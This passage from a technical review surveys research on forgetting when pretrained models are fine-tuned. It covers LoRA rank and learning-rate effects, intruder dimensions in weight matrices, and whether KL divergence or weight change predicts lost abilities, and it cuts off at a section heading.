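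In *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of rank on forgetting more carefully than most studies. They trained image classifiers to recognise types of car, flower, aircraft and bird, one after another, and added each LoRA update to the weights before starting the next task. They kept the learning rate fixed and set α to twice the rank, which kept the scaling factor α/r fixed too. In a vision transformer, which has a similar design to a language model, average forgetting rose from 8.4 points at rank 1 to 16.2 at rank 8 and 27.9 at rank 32. In an older type of image network, it stayed at about 25–27 points between ranks 1 and 7.

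Fully training the same transformer matrices caused 63.3 points of forgetting. But Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues used the same learning rate as for LoRA, and full fine-tuning normally needs a much lower one. The final model averaged only 12.7% accuracy across all the tasks, which suggests that the learning rate was too high. The rise in forgetting between LoRA ranks is therefore better evidence about the effect of rank than the jump from LoRA to full training.

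Language models don't always forget more at higher ranks, since a higher rank allows more change but doesn't require it. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, Qwen lost 12.1 points of general ability at rank 16 and 8.8 at rank 32. The Llama model lost the most at rank 4, the lowest rank tested.

Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, across 14 models, so using the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage. Biderman and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00001, for both methods in continued pretraining on Python, although they recommend a rate about ten times higher for LoRA in instruction tuning. LoRA may therefore have learned and forgotten less than it would have at its best rate.

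Tuning the learning rate separately for each method doesn't remove the problem if researchers choose the rate that gives the best score on the new task. In Biderman and colleagues' search, full fine-tuning did best at 0.00005 on programming instructions and at 0.00001 on mathematical word problems. The higher rate may partly explain why full fine-tuning caused so much more forgetting on the programming data. Two other rates gave at least 90% of the best programming score, so a lower one might have preserved more old knowledge with only a small drop in that score.

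Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates. Accuracy on the new task was similar across these rates, but higher rates caused more forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

Raising the rank r while keeping the scaling constant α fixed makes the multiplier α/r smaller. Changing α also changes how fast the model learns. With the common Adam optimiser, doubling α has essentially the same effect as doubling the learning rate of the matrix B. Researchers therefore can't isolate the effect of α without accounting for the learning rate.

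This may be partly why the recommendations differ. Biderman and colleagues found α = 2r crucial at high ranks. At rank 256, α = 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines kept α at 32 for all ranks and couldn't improve on it. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that α = 8 and α = 2r gave similar accuracy on the new tasks, but models with α = 8 forgot more. The α = 8 updates also had a much lower effective rank, so in this case more forgetting went with more concentrated updates.

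Hu and colleagues originally applied LoRA mainly to attention matrices. Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines both found that LoRA on attention matrices alone learns less than LoRA on feed-forward matrices, and that adapting both is little or no better than adapting only the feed-forward ones. The number of parameters doesn't explain the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only LoRA at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward LoRA at rank 128, even though it had slightly more trainable parameters (about 250 million versus about 240 million).

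Freezing some layers protects their weights but can push more of the change into the others. In Kalajdzievski's experiment, training only the top three layers updated about 607 million parameters, close to the 640 million in LoRA at rank 256 across all layers. Training only the top layers caused more forgetting than predicted from its fine-tuning loss, so concentrating the change in a few layers may erase more pretrained knowledge than spreading it through the model.

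The choice of layers also complicates the main comparison on code and mathematics. In their LoRA models, Biderman and colleagues froze the input and output embeddings, which convert tokens into the model's internal numbers and back. Full fine-tuning can change these embeddings, and a change to a token's embedding affects every text in which that token appears. Some of LoRA's advantage could therefore come from freezing the embeddings rather than from the low rank of its updates to other layers.

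## When does a low-rank update do more damage than a spread-out one?

LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning after training on one task, but it caused more at the highest learning rates that Shuttleworth and colleagues tried. They traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a few strong directions that it adds to the weight matrices and that full fine-tuning rarely adds.

### New directions at the top of a matrix

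The weight update has a singular value decomposition, and so does the whole matrix, both before and after fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the pretrained matrix with the fine-tuned one. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions generally matched ones that were already there. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the old ones. The researchers call these intruder dimensions and count them as follows:

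1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix and of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Take the output patterns of the k strongest directions in the fine-tuned matrix (usually k = 10).
3. Compare each one with every output pattern of the pretrained matrix, using cosine similarity and ignoring the sign.
4. Count it as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.
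5. Add up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

An intruder can still be a mixture of old patterns. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a pattern made of equal parts of all 4,096 old ones has a similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, to each of them.

One way to create an intruder is to add a random direction that is stronger than any in the pretrained matrix. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every old one, and this one ranks first by strength. LoRA training does something similar more gradually. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one intruder through training and found that it grew stronger, rose in the ranking, and kept changing direction.

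Intruders appeared in Llama-2-7B after LoRA training at ranks up to 256, but not in a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048. They appeared consistently in RoBERTa-base at ranks up to 16. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions.

This pattern suggests that low rank causes intruders, but the RoBERTa runs also differed in learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues set α to twice the rank and kept the product of α and the learning rate constant, so the learning rate at rank 1 was 64 times the rate at rank 64. In their tests, higher learning rates produced more intruders at the same rank.

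*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) kept the learning rate fixed and found the opposite trend. In Mistral-7B, the share of matrices with an intruder rose from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. The learning rate had an even larger effect. At rank 256, raising it from 0.000025 to 0.0008 increased the share from 0% to 100%. At low to moderately high ranks, then, rank alone doesn't determine whether intruders appear.

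### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with rank-8 LoRA at different learning rates and counted the intruders at each stage of training. Models with more intruders had forgotten more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either model.

Longer training and higher learning rates also make the whole update larger, so these correlations don't show that intruders are the cause. To test this, the researchers edited the fine-tuned weights:

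W_edited = W_fine-tuned − (1 − λ)σuvᵀ

Here σuvᵀ is the strongest intruder in the matrix. Setting λ to 1 leaves it unchanged, and setting λ to 0 removes it. The table shows some of the results, with forgetting measured by the rise in loss on pretraining text.

| Model, task and LoRA rank | λ | Change in forgetting | Change in new-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.3 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
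| Llama-2-7B, mathematics, rank 16 | 0.3 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, programming, rank 64 | 0.3 | −12.7% | −5.0% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.7 | −33.2% | 0.0% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.1 | −52.0% | −3.3% |
| RoBERTa, sentence entailment, rank 1 | 0.1 | −13.3% | −18.7% |

In the first row, weakening the intruder dimensions cut forgetting by a third with almost no loss of accuracy. The trade-off was worse in other cases, especially at low ranks, where a single direction holds much of what the model learned. Weakening them only mildly was safer. With λ at 0.7, forgetting fell by 9–33% in six RoBERTa models, and accuracy changed by between −0.6% and +1.3%.

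For comparison, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened a pretrained direction of similar strength next to the intruder, and forgetting increased. This control shows that such edits can affect the model, but it was likely to do harm because it removes part of what the model learned in pretraining. A closer comparison would weaken an equally strong part of the LoRA update that isn't an intruder, because Huang and colleagues found that shrinking the whole update can also restore old abilities.

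Even the strongest edits to the RoBERTa models left about half or more of the forgetting in place. Some of what remained may come from weaker intruders, since the researchers edited only the strongest one in each matrix.

### How strong must an update be?

Xie and Alanwar worked out the strength at which an intruder should appear. They take a trained LoRA update, or adapter, and multiply it by an adjustable factor s:

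W + sγBA

The constant γ is LoRA's usual multiplier, α/r. Setting s to 0 gives the pretrained matrix, and setting it to 1 gives the model as trained. They predict that an intruder appears when s reaches

s* = θ̄/(γσ₁(BA))

The denominator is the strength of the update's strongest direction. The numerator, θ̄, is the strength a new direction needs to stand out in that pretrained matrix.

Suppose θ̄ is 3, γ is 2 and σ₁(BA) is 1. The update's strongest direction then has a strength of 2, and s* is 3/2 = 1.5, so the trained model, at s = 1, is below the threshold. Doubling BA raises the strength to 4 and lowers s* to 0.75, so the trained model is past the threshold.

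If training spreads the same Frobenius norm of 4 evenly over 400 directions, each has a strength of only 0.2, a fifteenth of the threshold in this example. A low-rank update concentrates the change in fewer directions, so it crosses the threshold more easily than a spread-out update of the same total size.

Xie and Alanwar calculate θ̄ from the pretrained singular values alone. For a square matrix, their formula simplifies to

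1/θ̄ = the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²) over all the singular values σᵢ

where z is a value just above the largest one. If z is 10 and nearly all the singular values are close to 0, θ̄ is about 10. If nearly all of them are 8, θ̄ is only 3.6. A new direction can therefore reach the top more easily when the old ones are already strong, because the matrix already amplifies most inputs and the update only has to add the difference.

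The formula assumes the update points in random directions relative to the pretrained ones. It also depends on how far z is above the largest singular value. Over the range Xie and Alanwar tested, varying this distance typically changed θ̄ by a factor of a little over two in their main language models.

### Tests of the threshold

Xie and Alanwar tested the formula on 18 adapters for seven models, with 9,840 measurements on individual weight matrices. For each matrix, they increased s in small steps until an intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases, above the 70% pass mark they had set in advance.

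That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because thresholds within one adapter are similar. Giving every matrix the adapter's median measured threshold was right 83% of the time. But that rule requires measuring the thresholds first, whereas the formula predicts from the weights. The formula also ranked a matrix with an intruder as more at risk than one without in about 89% of pairs.

A simpler rule, which replaces θ̄ with the largest pretrained singular value, was within a factor of two only 71% of the time, although it ordered the matrices slightly better than the main formula. Averaging two versions of the formula that treat unusually large singular values differently raised the share within a factor of two to 98%. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their own results, but it reached 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained.

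Real intruders typically appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Accounting for how the strongest update direction lined up with the pretrained ones removed about half of this gap. Considering all the update's directions removed most of the rest, since any of them may be the first to cross.

Forgetting increased at roughly the strength where intruders appeared. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as Xie and Alanwar scaled four adapters up.

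| Model, training data and rank | Median measured threshold | Perplexity at s = 1 | At s = 2 | At s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Mamba-2.8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | not given |

Intruders also appear in Mamba, which has no attention layers, so they aren't specific to attention. How often they appear depends heavily on the base model. With the same training recipe at rank 256, 91% of Mistral's matrices had an intruder at s = 1, compared with 8–17% for Qwen and Llama and none for OLMo 2.

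Scaling up an adapter both enlarges it and creates intruders, and either effect could explain the rise in perplexity. To separate the two, Xie and Alanwar strengthened only the layers that the formula placed above the threshold, then only those it placed below, keeping the total Frobenius norm the same. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above the threshold, and to 39 when they strengthened those below. In Qwen and Llama, the increase was only about 1.5 times as large for the layers above the threshold as for those below.

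The factor of 240 exaggerates the difference, because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss. The loss rose by about 7.6 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of 3.6. The experiments also used adapters at two to four times their trained strength, and they compared different layers, some of which may be more sensitive for unrelated reasons. They still show that the total size of an update doesn't determine the damage by itself.

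In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar controlled the shape of the update more closely, but they counted intruders and didn't measure forgetting. They added artificial updates of equal norm to about 24 Qwen matrices. A single random direction produced an intruder in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Spreading the same norm over 16 random directions tripled the strength required. A single direction aligned with the strongest pretrained directions never produced an intruder.

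Xie and Alanwar also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data and for as many steps as with LoRA. The updates spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama, measured by participation ratio. Outside the top pretrained directions, the strongest part of the update typically reached only 0.5% of the threshold for creating an intruder in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama.

Xie and Alanwar attribute this to spreading, which is probably only part of the reason. An update spread evenly over 385 directions is about 20 times weaker in each one than a single-direction update with the same norm. The rest of the gap suggests that the updates were also smaller overall, or that much of their strength lay in the top pretrained directions, which this measurement leaves out.

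### Using the threshold to reduce forgetting

If intruders cause forgetting, keeping each layer below its threshold should reduce it. Xie and Alanwar did this by capping α for each layer before training, using one constant estimated from an earlier run. They tested the method on Mistral at rank 256, where LoRA did the most damage. The table includes an ordinary LoRA run at half the learning rate. The pretrained model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday scenes.

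| Training | Rise in perplexity | HellaSwag | GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.71 | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| LoRA with capped α | 1.77 | 57.8–58.5% | 66.0–68.4% |
| LoRA at half the learning rate | 1.12 | 59.0% | 68.8% |

(The accuracy ranges cover several versions of the cap.)

The caps cut forgetting by 62% without reducing mathematics accuracy, but lowering α by the same amount in every layer worked about as well. Halving the learning rate did slightly better on every measure in the table and reduced the share of layers above the threshold from 91% to 27%. The benefit therefore came mainly from weakening the whole update, and the layer-by-layer predictions added little.

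The threshold still helps predict whether a weaker update is worth trying. Qwen was already well below its threshold, and capping α changed almost nothing. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise in Qwen's perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14, with no clear effect on its benchmark scores. But the threshold isn't a sharp boundary between safe and harmful updates. When Xie and Alanwar strengthened Qwen's weaker layers towards their thresholds, perplexity rose by 0.99 instead of 0.35.

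### Training on one task after another

Intruders may do more harm when a model learns several tasks in a row, because each new update can add its own. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by training RoBERTa in sequence on the six tasks from their single-task comparison. After each task, they permanently added the LoRA update to the weights and started a new one. Before each test, they retrained the final classification layer for the task being tested, since it might otherwise be set up for a different one. A low score therefore meant that the model's internal features had become less useful for that task.

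LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning, at every rank tested. The lowest ranks did worst and had the most intruder dimensions, whose number grew with each task. Full fine-tuning left the strongest pretrained directions largely in place.

This is the opposite of the usual single-task result, and accumulated intruders are a plausible reason. But the researchers again trained the low-rank models at higher learning rates, and they didn't test whether removing the accumulated intruders restored the old abilities.

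LoRA sometimes forgets less than full fine-tuning when a model learns tasks in sequence. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found this in similar kinds of model. Full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because it had learned more to begin with. In a longer run of six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting stayed near zero for several tasks, then jumped when the model began QNLI, a question-answering task. Most of the loss was on one earlier task, MRPC, so a low average can hide a severe drop on one task.

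The same experiments included ordinary training with most of the model frozen. Forgetting fell sharply once more than about 95% of the parameters were frozen. LoRA's advantage in those experiments may therefore come partly from freezing so much of the model rather than from the low rank of its updates.

Developers also combine adapters trained by different people, adding them to the same model one by one. Published evaluations regularly report losses of more than 20 points when developers do this without special precautions. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) warns that public collections contain defective adapters, and that just one can make the combined model appear to have forgotten catastrophically. Such losses are weak evidence about low-rank updates in general unless the researchers also tested each adapter alone.

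### What the intruder count misses

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, object to using cosine similarity to identify intruders because reordering a layer's internal units can lower the similarity, as it can for whole weight matrices, without changing the model's outputs. In their example, swapping the two rows of a small matrix lowers the highest similarity between old and new output patterns to about 0.74. Reordering a large matrix can lower it much further.

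The example shows that a low cosine similarity doesn't prove a model has forgotten anything. But the example doesn't account for the intruders in LoRA models, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and nothing in training favors reordering whole layers. The editing experiments also linked those intruders directly to forgetting.

The count also has a more practical problem, because it compares patterns one at a time. A pattern made of equal parts of five strong pretrained patterns has a similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, to each of them. At a threshold of 0.5 it counts as an intruder, even though it combines only pretrained patterns.

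Wang and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, under which a new pattern is an intruder only if almost none of it lies in the space spanned by the pretrained output patterns that hold most of the matrix's energy. This handles the five-pattern mixture correctly. Reordering the units can still change the result, although Wang and colleagues describe the definition as unaffected by reordering. For example, if a matrix produces output only in its first unit, swapping the first two units puts all the output outside the original space.

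When Wang and colleagues removed the part of LoRA updates that lay outside the main pretrained space, performance on other tasks often partly recovered. They also designed a fine-tuning method, VeFA, that never leaves the space spanned by the pretrained output patterns. It multiplies each input to a layer by a trained factor and keeps the pretrained matrix fixed:

W_fine-tuned = W(I + Λ)

Here I is the identity matrix and Λ is a diagonal matrix of trained numbers. Each test trained a model on one of seven image datasets and measured its accuracy on the others. Accuracy fell by an average of 4.5 points with LoRA and 0.1 with VeFA. VeFA had only a quarter as many trainable numbers, so the restriction on output patterns may not be the only reason it lost less accuracy. But VeFA's update, WΛ, can have full rank, so low rank wasn't what protected the old abilities.

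### Which pretrained directions are safest to train?

Another way to limit damage is to choose which directions of the pretrained matrix the update starts from. PiSSA starts from the strongest directions, while MiLoRA starts from the weakest, on the theory that pretraining relies on them least. In *Least but not Last*, Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026) tried starting points in between.

The experiments used an image classifier whose main matrices have 768 directions and trained 32 consecutive directions at a time. Forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy on ImageNet, the classifier's original task. The table gives averages over six of the eleven new datasets.

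| Starting directions | New-task accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–32, the strongest (PiSSA) | 90.8% | 7.9 |
| 129–160 | 91.1% | 3.2 |
| 257–288 | 91.1% | 3.2 |
| 513–544 | 91.2% | 3.5 |
| 737–768, the weakest (MiLoRA) | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.8% | 10.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 90.9% | 8.5 |

Starting from directions in the middle of the strength ranking caused less than half as much forgetting as starting from the strongest ones. Ordinary LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning after runs of up to 200 passes through the data.

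The result for the weakest directions is surprising because deleting them from the pretrained model does little harm. Quercia and colleagues found that the trained part rotates away from its starting directions during training and also changes how the matrix acts along other pretrained directions. Starting from the strongest or weakest directions disturbed the strongest ones more than starting from the middle did.

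The advantage was less clear in Llama-2-7B. With a high learning rate, starting from middle directions gave about 42–43% accuracy on mathematics, while some runs that started from either end became unstable. PiSSA did better at its usual, lower learning rate, where it reached 39.5% with slightly less forgetting than the middle-direction runs at the high rate. On common-sense questions, the starting point made little difference to learning or forgetting in most cases. Middle directions therefore seem to help mainly by making high learning rates safer.

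*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* applies a related idea to full fine-tuning. It adds a penalty for changing how the strongest pretrained directions act on one another:

penalty = λ‖Uₖᵀ(W − W₀)Vₖ‖²

Here W₀ is the pretrained matrix, and Uₖ and Vₖ hold the output and input patterns of its k strongest directions. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. The penalty discourages these directions from rotating into one another or changing strength, and leaves the rest of the matrix free to change. The researchers set k to 768 and trained three models on mathematics. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, on six mathematics tests and on six tests of other abilities.

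| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with penalty | Other tests, ordinary | Other tests, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +8.1 | +8.4 | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.3 | +2.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | −1.0 | +0.2 | −6.2 | −4.6 |

The penalty halved the loss of other abilities in the larger Qwen model and reduced it by about a quarter in the smaller one. Mathematics scores rose slightly, so the models didn't keep their old abilities just by learning less.

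These directions were chosen as a substitute for measuring curvature because finding them takes less computation. In the first attention layer, a block covering about 5% of the matrix held about 20% of the gradient energy, a rough measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes there. By this measure, the block is about four times as sensitive as average, but about 80% of the sensitivity lies outside it, which may be one reason much of the forgetting remained.

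### Forgetting without intruders

Full fine-tuning often causes more forgetting than LoRA after a single task, even though it creates almost no intruders among the strongest directions, so intruders can't be the only cause of forgetting.

Rotation of the existing directions may be another cause. With a similarity threshold of 0.5, a pretrained output pattern can turn by almost 60 degrees without counting as an intruder. At that angle, the difference between the old and new patterns is nearly as large as the old pattern. The experiments with the rotation penalty suggest that changes among the strongest directions cause some of the forgetting in full fine-tuning.

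Many weak changes could also add up, because the curvature argument has no threshold below which a change is harmless. If the old loss is equally sensitive to all the directions involved, 400 changes of strength 0.2 do as much damage as one of strength 4, even though none of the 400 comes close to creating an intruder. A full fine-tuning update can therefore create no intruders and still damage old abilities, if it is large enough or points in sensitive enough directions.

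Counting only the ten strongest directions may also miss some intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues included weaker directions in models trained on programming instructions, they found similar numbers of intruders with full fine-tuning and LoRA. Yet in Biderman and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning forgot far more than LoRA after training on the same dataset.

Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that, of two models that do equally well on the new task, developers should choose the one with fewer intruders. This is reasonable advice for choosing between LoRA runs on the same base model, but it would often favour a fully fine-tuned model over a LoRA model even when the fully fine-tuned model had forgotten more.

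## Does the size of the weight change predict how much is forgotten?

If small updates explain why old knowledge survives, models whose weights moved further should forget more. In the most direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change was only loosely related to forgetting. The change in the model's outputs on the new task was a much better predictor.

### Even digits, odd digits and clothes

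The test needed many training runs, so the researchers used a small three-layer network. They first trained it on two tasks together, using 500 images of clothing and 500 of handwritten digits. In the digit task, the network could answer with any digit of the same parity as the one in the image, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

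The digit task has many correct solutions, so two equally accurate networks can give very different answers. In one set of supervised runs, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In another, it was randomly 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits. In reinforcement learning, the network chose its own answers and received a reward for any correct one. Varying the learning rate and including checkpoints from partway through training gave about 500 models per method.

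To measure the change in outputs, they used the KL divergence between the original probabilities p₀ and the fine-tuned probabilities p, averaged over images from the new task:

KL = Σ p₀(y) ln(p₀(y)/p(y))

Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. One fine-tuned network gives each even digit 19.8% and each odd digit 0.2%. Another gives the digit 0 a probability of 98.2% and every other digit 0.2%. Both put 99% of the probability on even digits, which all count as correct. But the KL divergence from the original is 0.14 for the first and 3.2 for the second.

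The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, using a quadratic curve fitted across all the training methods.

| Measure of change | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, as defined above | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
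| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

The size of the weight change partly predicts how much a network forgets, with a correlation of about 0.76 (R² = 0.58). But some networks' weights changed a lot without any forgetting, and other networks forgot after only a small change.

The Fisher-weighted result is the hardest to reconcile with the curvature argument. This measure counts weight changes more heavily when they affect the outputs on clothing images, so it should predict forgetting well if the updates are small. But it did no better than the spectral norm, possibly because some runs moved the weights too far for the second-order approximation to hold.

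Rank could not explain any of the variation in forgetting because every training method produced full-rank updates. This result concerns only the strict count of directions, so effective rank could still have differed between runs. Sparsity could not explain the variation either, since it was only an effect of the 16-bit number format.

### Why training on a model's own answers changes it less

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from people or another model, and these may be very unlike anything the model being trained would have written. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers.

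In a simple version of this process, the model samples answers from its own distribution p and discards the wrong ones. If S is the set of correct answers and p(S) is their total probability, each correct answer now has probability p(y)/p(S). Call this filtered distribution p_S. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S)

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals p_S. Filtering therefore gives the fully correct distribution that is closest to the model's current one. In the digit example, it gives each even digit 20%, at a divergence of 0.11. Always answering 0 has a divergence of 1.7. (This proof uses KL divergence in the opposite direction from the best predictor in the table.)

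Reinforcement learning repeats the step with new answers as the model changes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for a simplified family of models, this process ends at the correct solution closest to the starting point. Neural networks don't generally meet the conditions of the proof, so for them the result only suggests a tendency toward that solution.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised training in that it trains on the model's own answers and also makes wrong answers less likely. To see which difference matters, the researchers trained a language model on science questions with four methods. Two used the model's own answers and two used outside answers, and one method in each pair also learned from mistakes. The two that used the model's own answers forgot less and had lower KL divergence. Learning from mistakes made little difference.

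They also ran an "oracle" version of supervised training on the digit task. For each image, they considered the label distributions that contain only correct answers, calculated which was closest to the original network's outputs, and drew the training labels from it. Networks trained on these labels forgot even less than networks trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

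The oracle run shows that the choice of correct answers can cause or prevent forgetting, even when the training method stays the same. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this with a proof that correct labels can still disturb a simple linear classifier's old predictions if the classifier also has to learn an arbitrary preference, such as answering 0 for every even number.

But the oracle run can't show that outputs affect forgetting independently of weights. A network's outputs change only because its weights do, so training on the oracle labels must also have produced a different weight update. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a larger KL divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

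### Weaker results in language models

The same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and tested its older abilities on six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged, while supervised training lowered them substantially. KL divergence still predicted forgetting well, explaining 71% of the variation. However, the figures for weight changes come only from the small network.

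Some later theoretical papers assume this relationship, including *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which relies on an assumed "KL-forgetting law" to argue that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting. Tests by other groups have given less support to such a law.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training and reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. It also found much less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised training, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in forgetting that KL divergence explains, which is about 0.27, compared with 0.71, although the two figures come from different kinds of fit.

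The table shows their results for two small models. Each cell gives the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL divergence.

| Model and new task | Supervised, original model's own answers | Supervised, a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
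| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 / 797 | 24.2 / 1,255 | −0.6 / 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 / 896 | 29.5 / 847 | 0.9 / 35 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has both the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the model with the higher KL divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. The scale also varies so much between tasks that a threshold from one would be useless for another. A KL divergence of 3 came with a 14-point loss in one case, while a divergence of 71 came with no loss in another.

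The models in the second column trained only on correct answers written by the original model, which is the filtered distribution the proof identifies as closest to the original. Yet one of them lost 34.6 points. The training data contained at most five answers per question, and the model went through them twice at a fairly high learning rate, so it probably learned those particular answers too strongly. A target close to the original model doesn't guarantee that training will stop there. When Chen, Razin and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent.

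They also found that the explicit KL penalty common in reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, which suggests that the fresh answers provide most of the protection. But in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, reinforcement learning began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a more optimistic result for a similar simplified model. If the old and new behaviours hardly overlap and the old one is already correct, the pressure on the old one is exponentially small.

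A smaller test by Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found no consistent relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. They used several methods to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on invented news stories or biomedical documents. For the news stories, the correlations were all positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, and they ranged from −0.55 to 0.39. Each correlation used only six runs, so even a correlation of 0.8 could plausibly arise by chance. These results don't refute the original finding, but they don't support it in this setting either.

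Their benchmark scores show a more basic limit of any single measure of change, which is that one update can harm some abilities much more than others. After full fine-tuning on the news stories, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 80.7% to 65.8% at following instructions and from 49.9% to 24.5% on hard mathematics, but only from 53.7% to 52.3% on a broad set of reasoning tasks. All three drops came from the same weight update, which has a single size and a single KL divergence on the new data. The abilities that suffered most were generally those the model had gained after pretraining.

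### Measuring the change on old inputs

KL divergence on the new task is convenient because it needs no old data, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on forgetting, which depends on what the model does with old inputs. *TMS* (2026) proves that KL divergence on old questions does give a limit. If the model's score on each old question lies between 0 and 1, its average score can change by no more than the average of √(2 × KL) over those questions. For example, if the KL divergence is 0.02 on every old question, accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points.

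In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the new-task measure works only when the old and new inputs are similar. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that handles images and text, on five recent and varied visual reasoning tasks in sequence. With a standard reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3% just after each task was learned to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. Supervised training caused about twice as much forgetting, with accuracy falling from 62.8% to 40.3%. Adding a KL penalty on the current task made the models learn less without reliably improving their final accuracy.

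Even when change is measured in a model's internal representations, the choice of inputs can reverse a comparison between methods. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares versions of LoRA with a memory that responds to short sequences of tokens. In one comparison, representations of general text changed by 6% with the memory and by 30% with a LoRA method that merged its updates. Yet loss on old tasks rose more with the memory, by 0.69 compared with 0.46. In another set of 18 combinations of task and method, change measured on the old tasks' own inputs correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.85).

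### When forgetting is the aim

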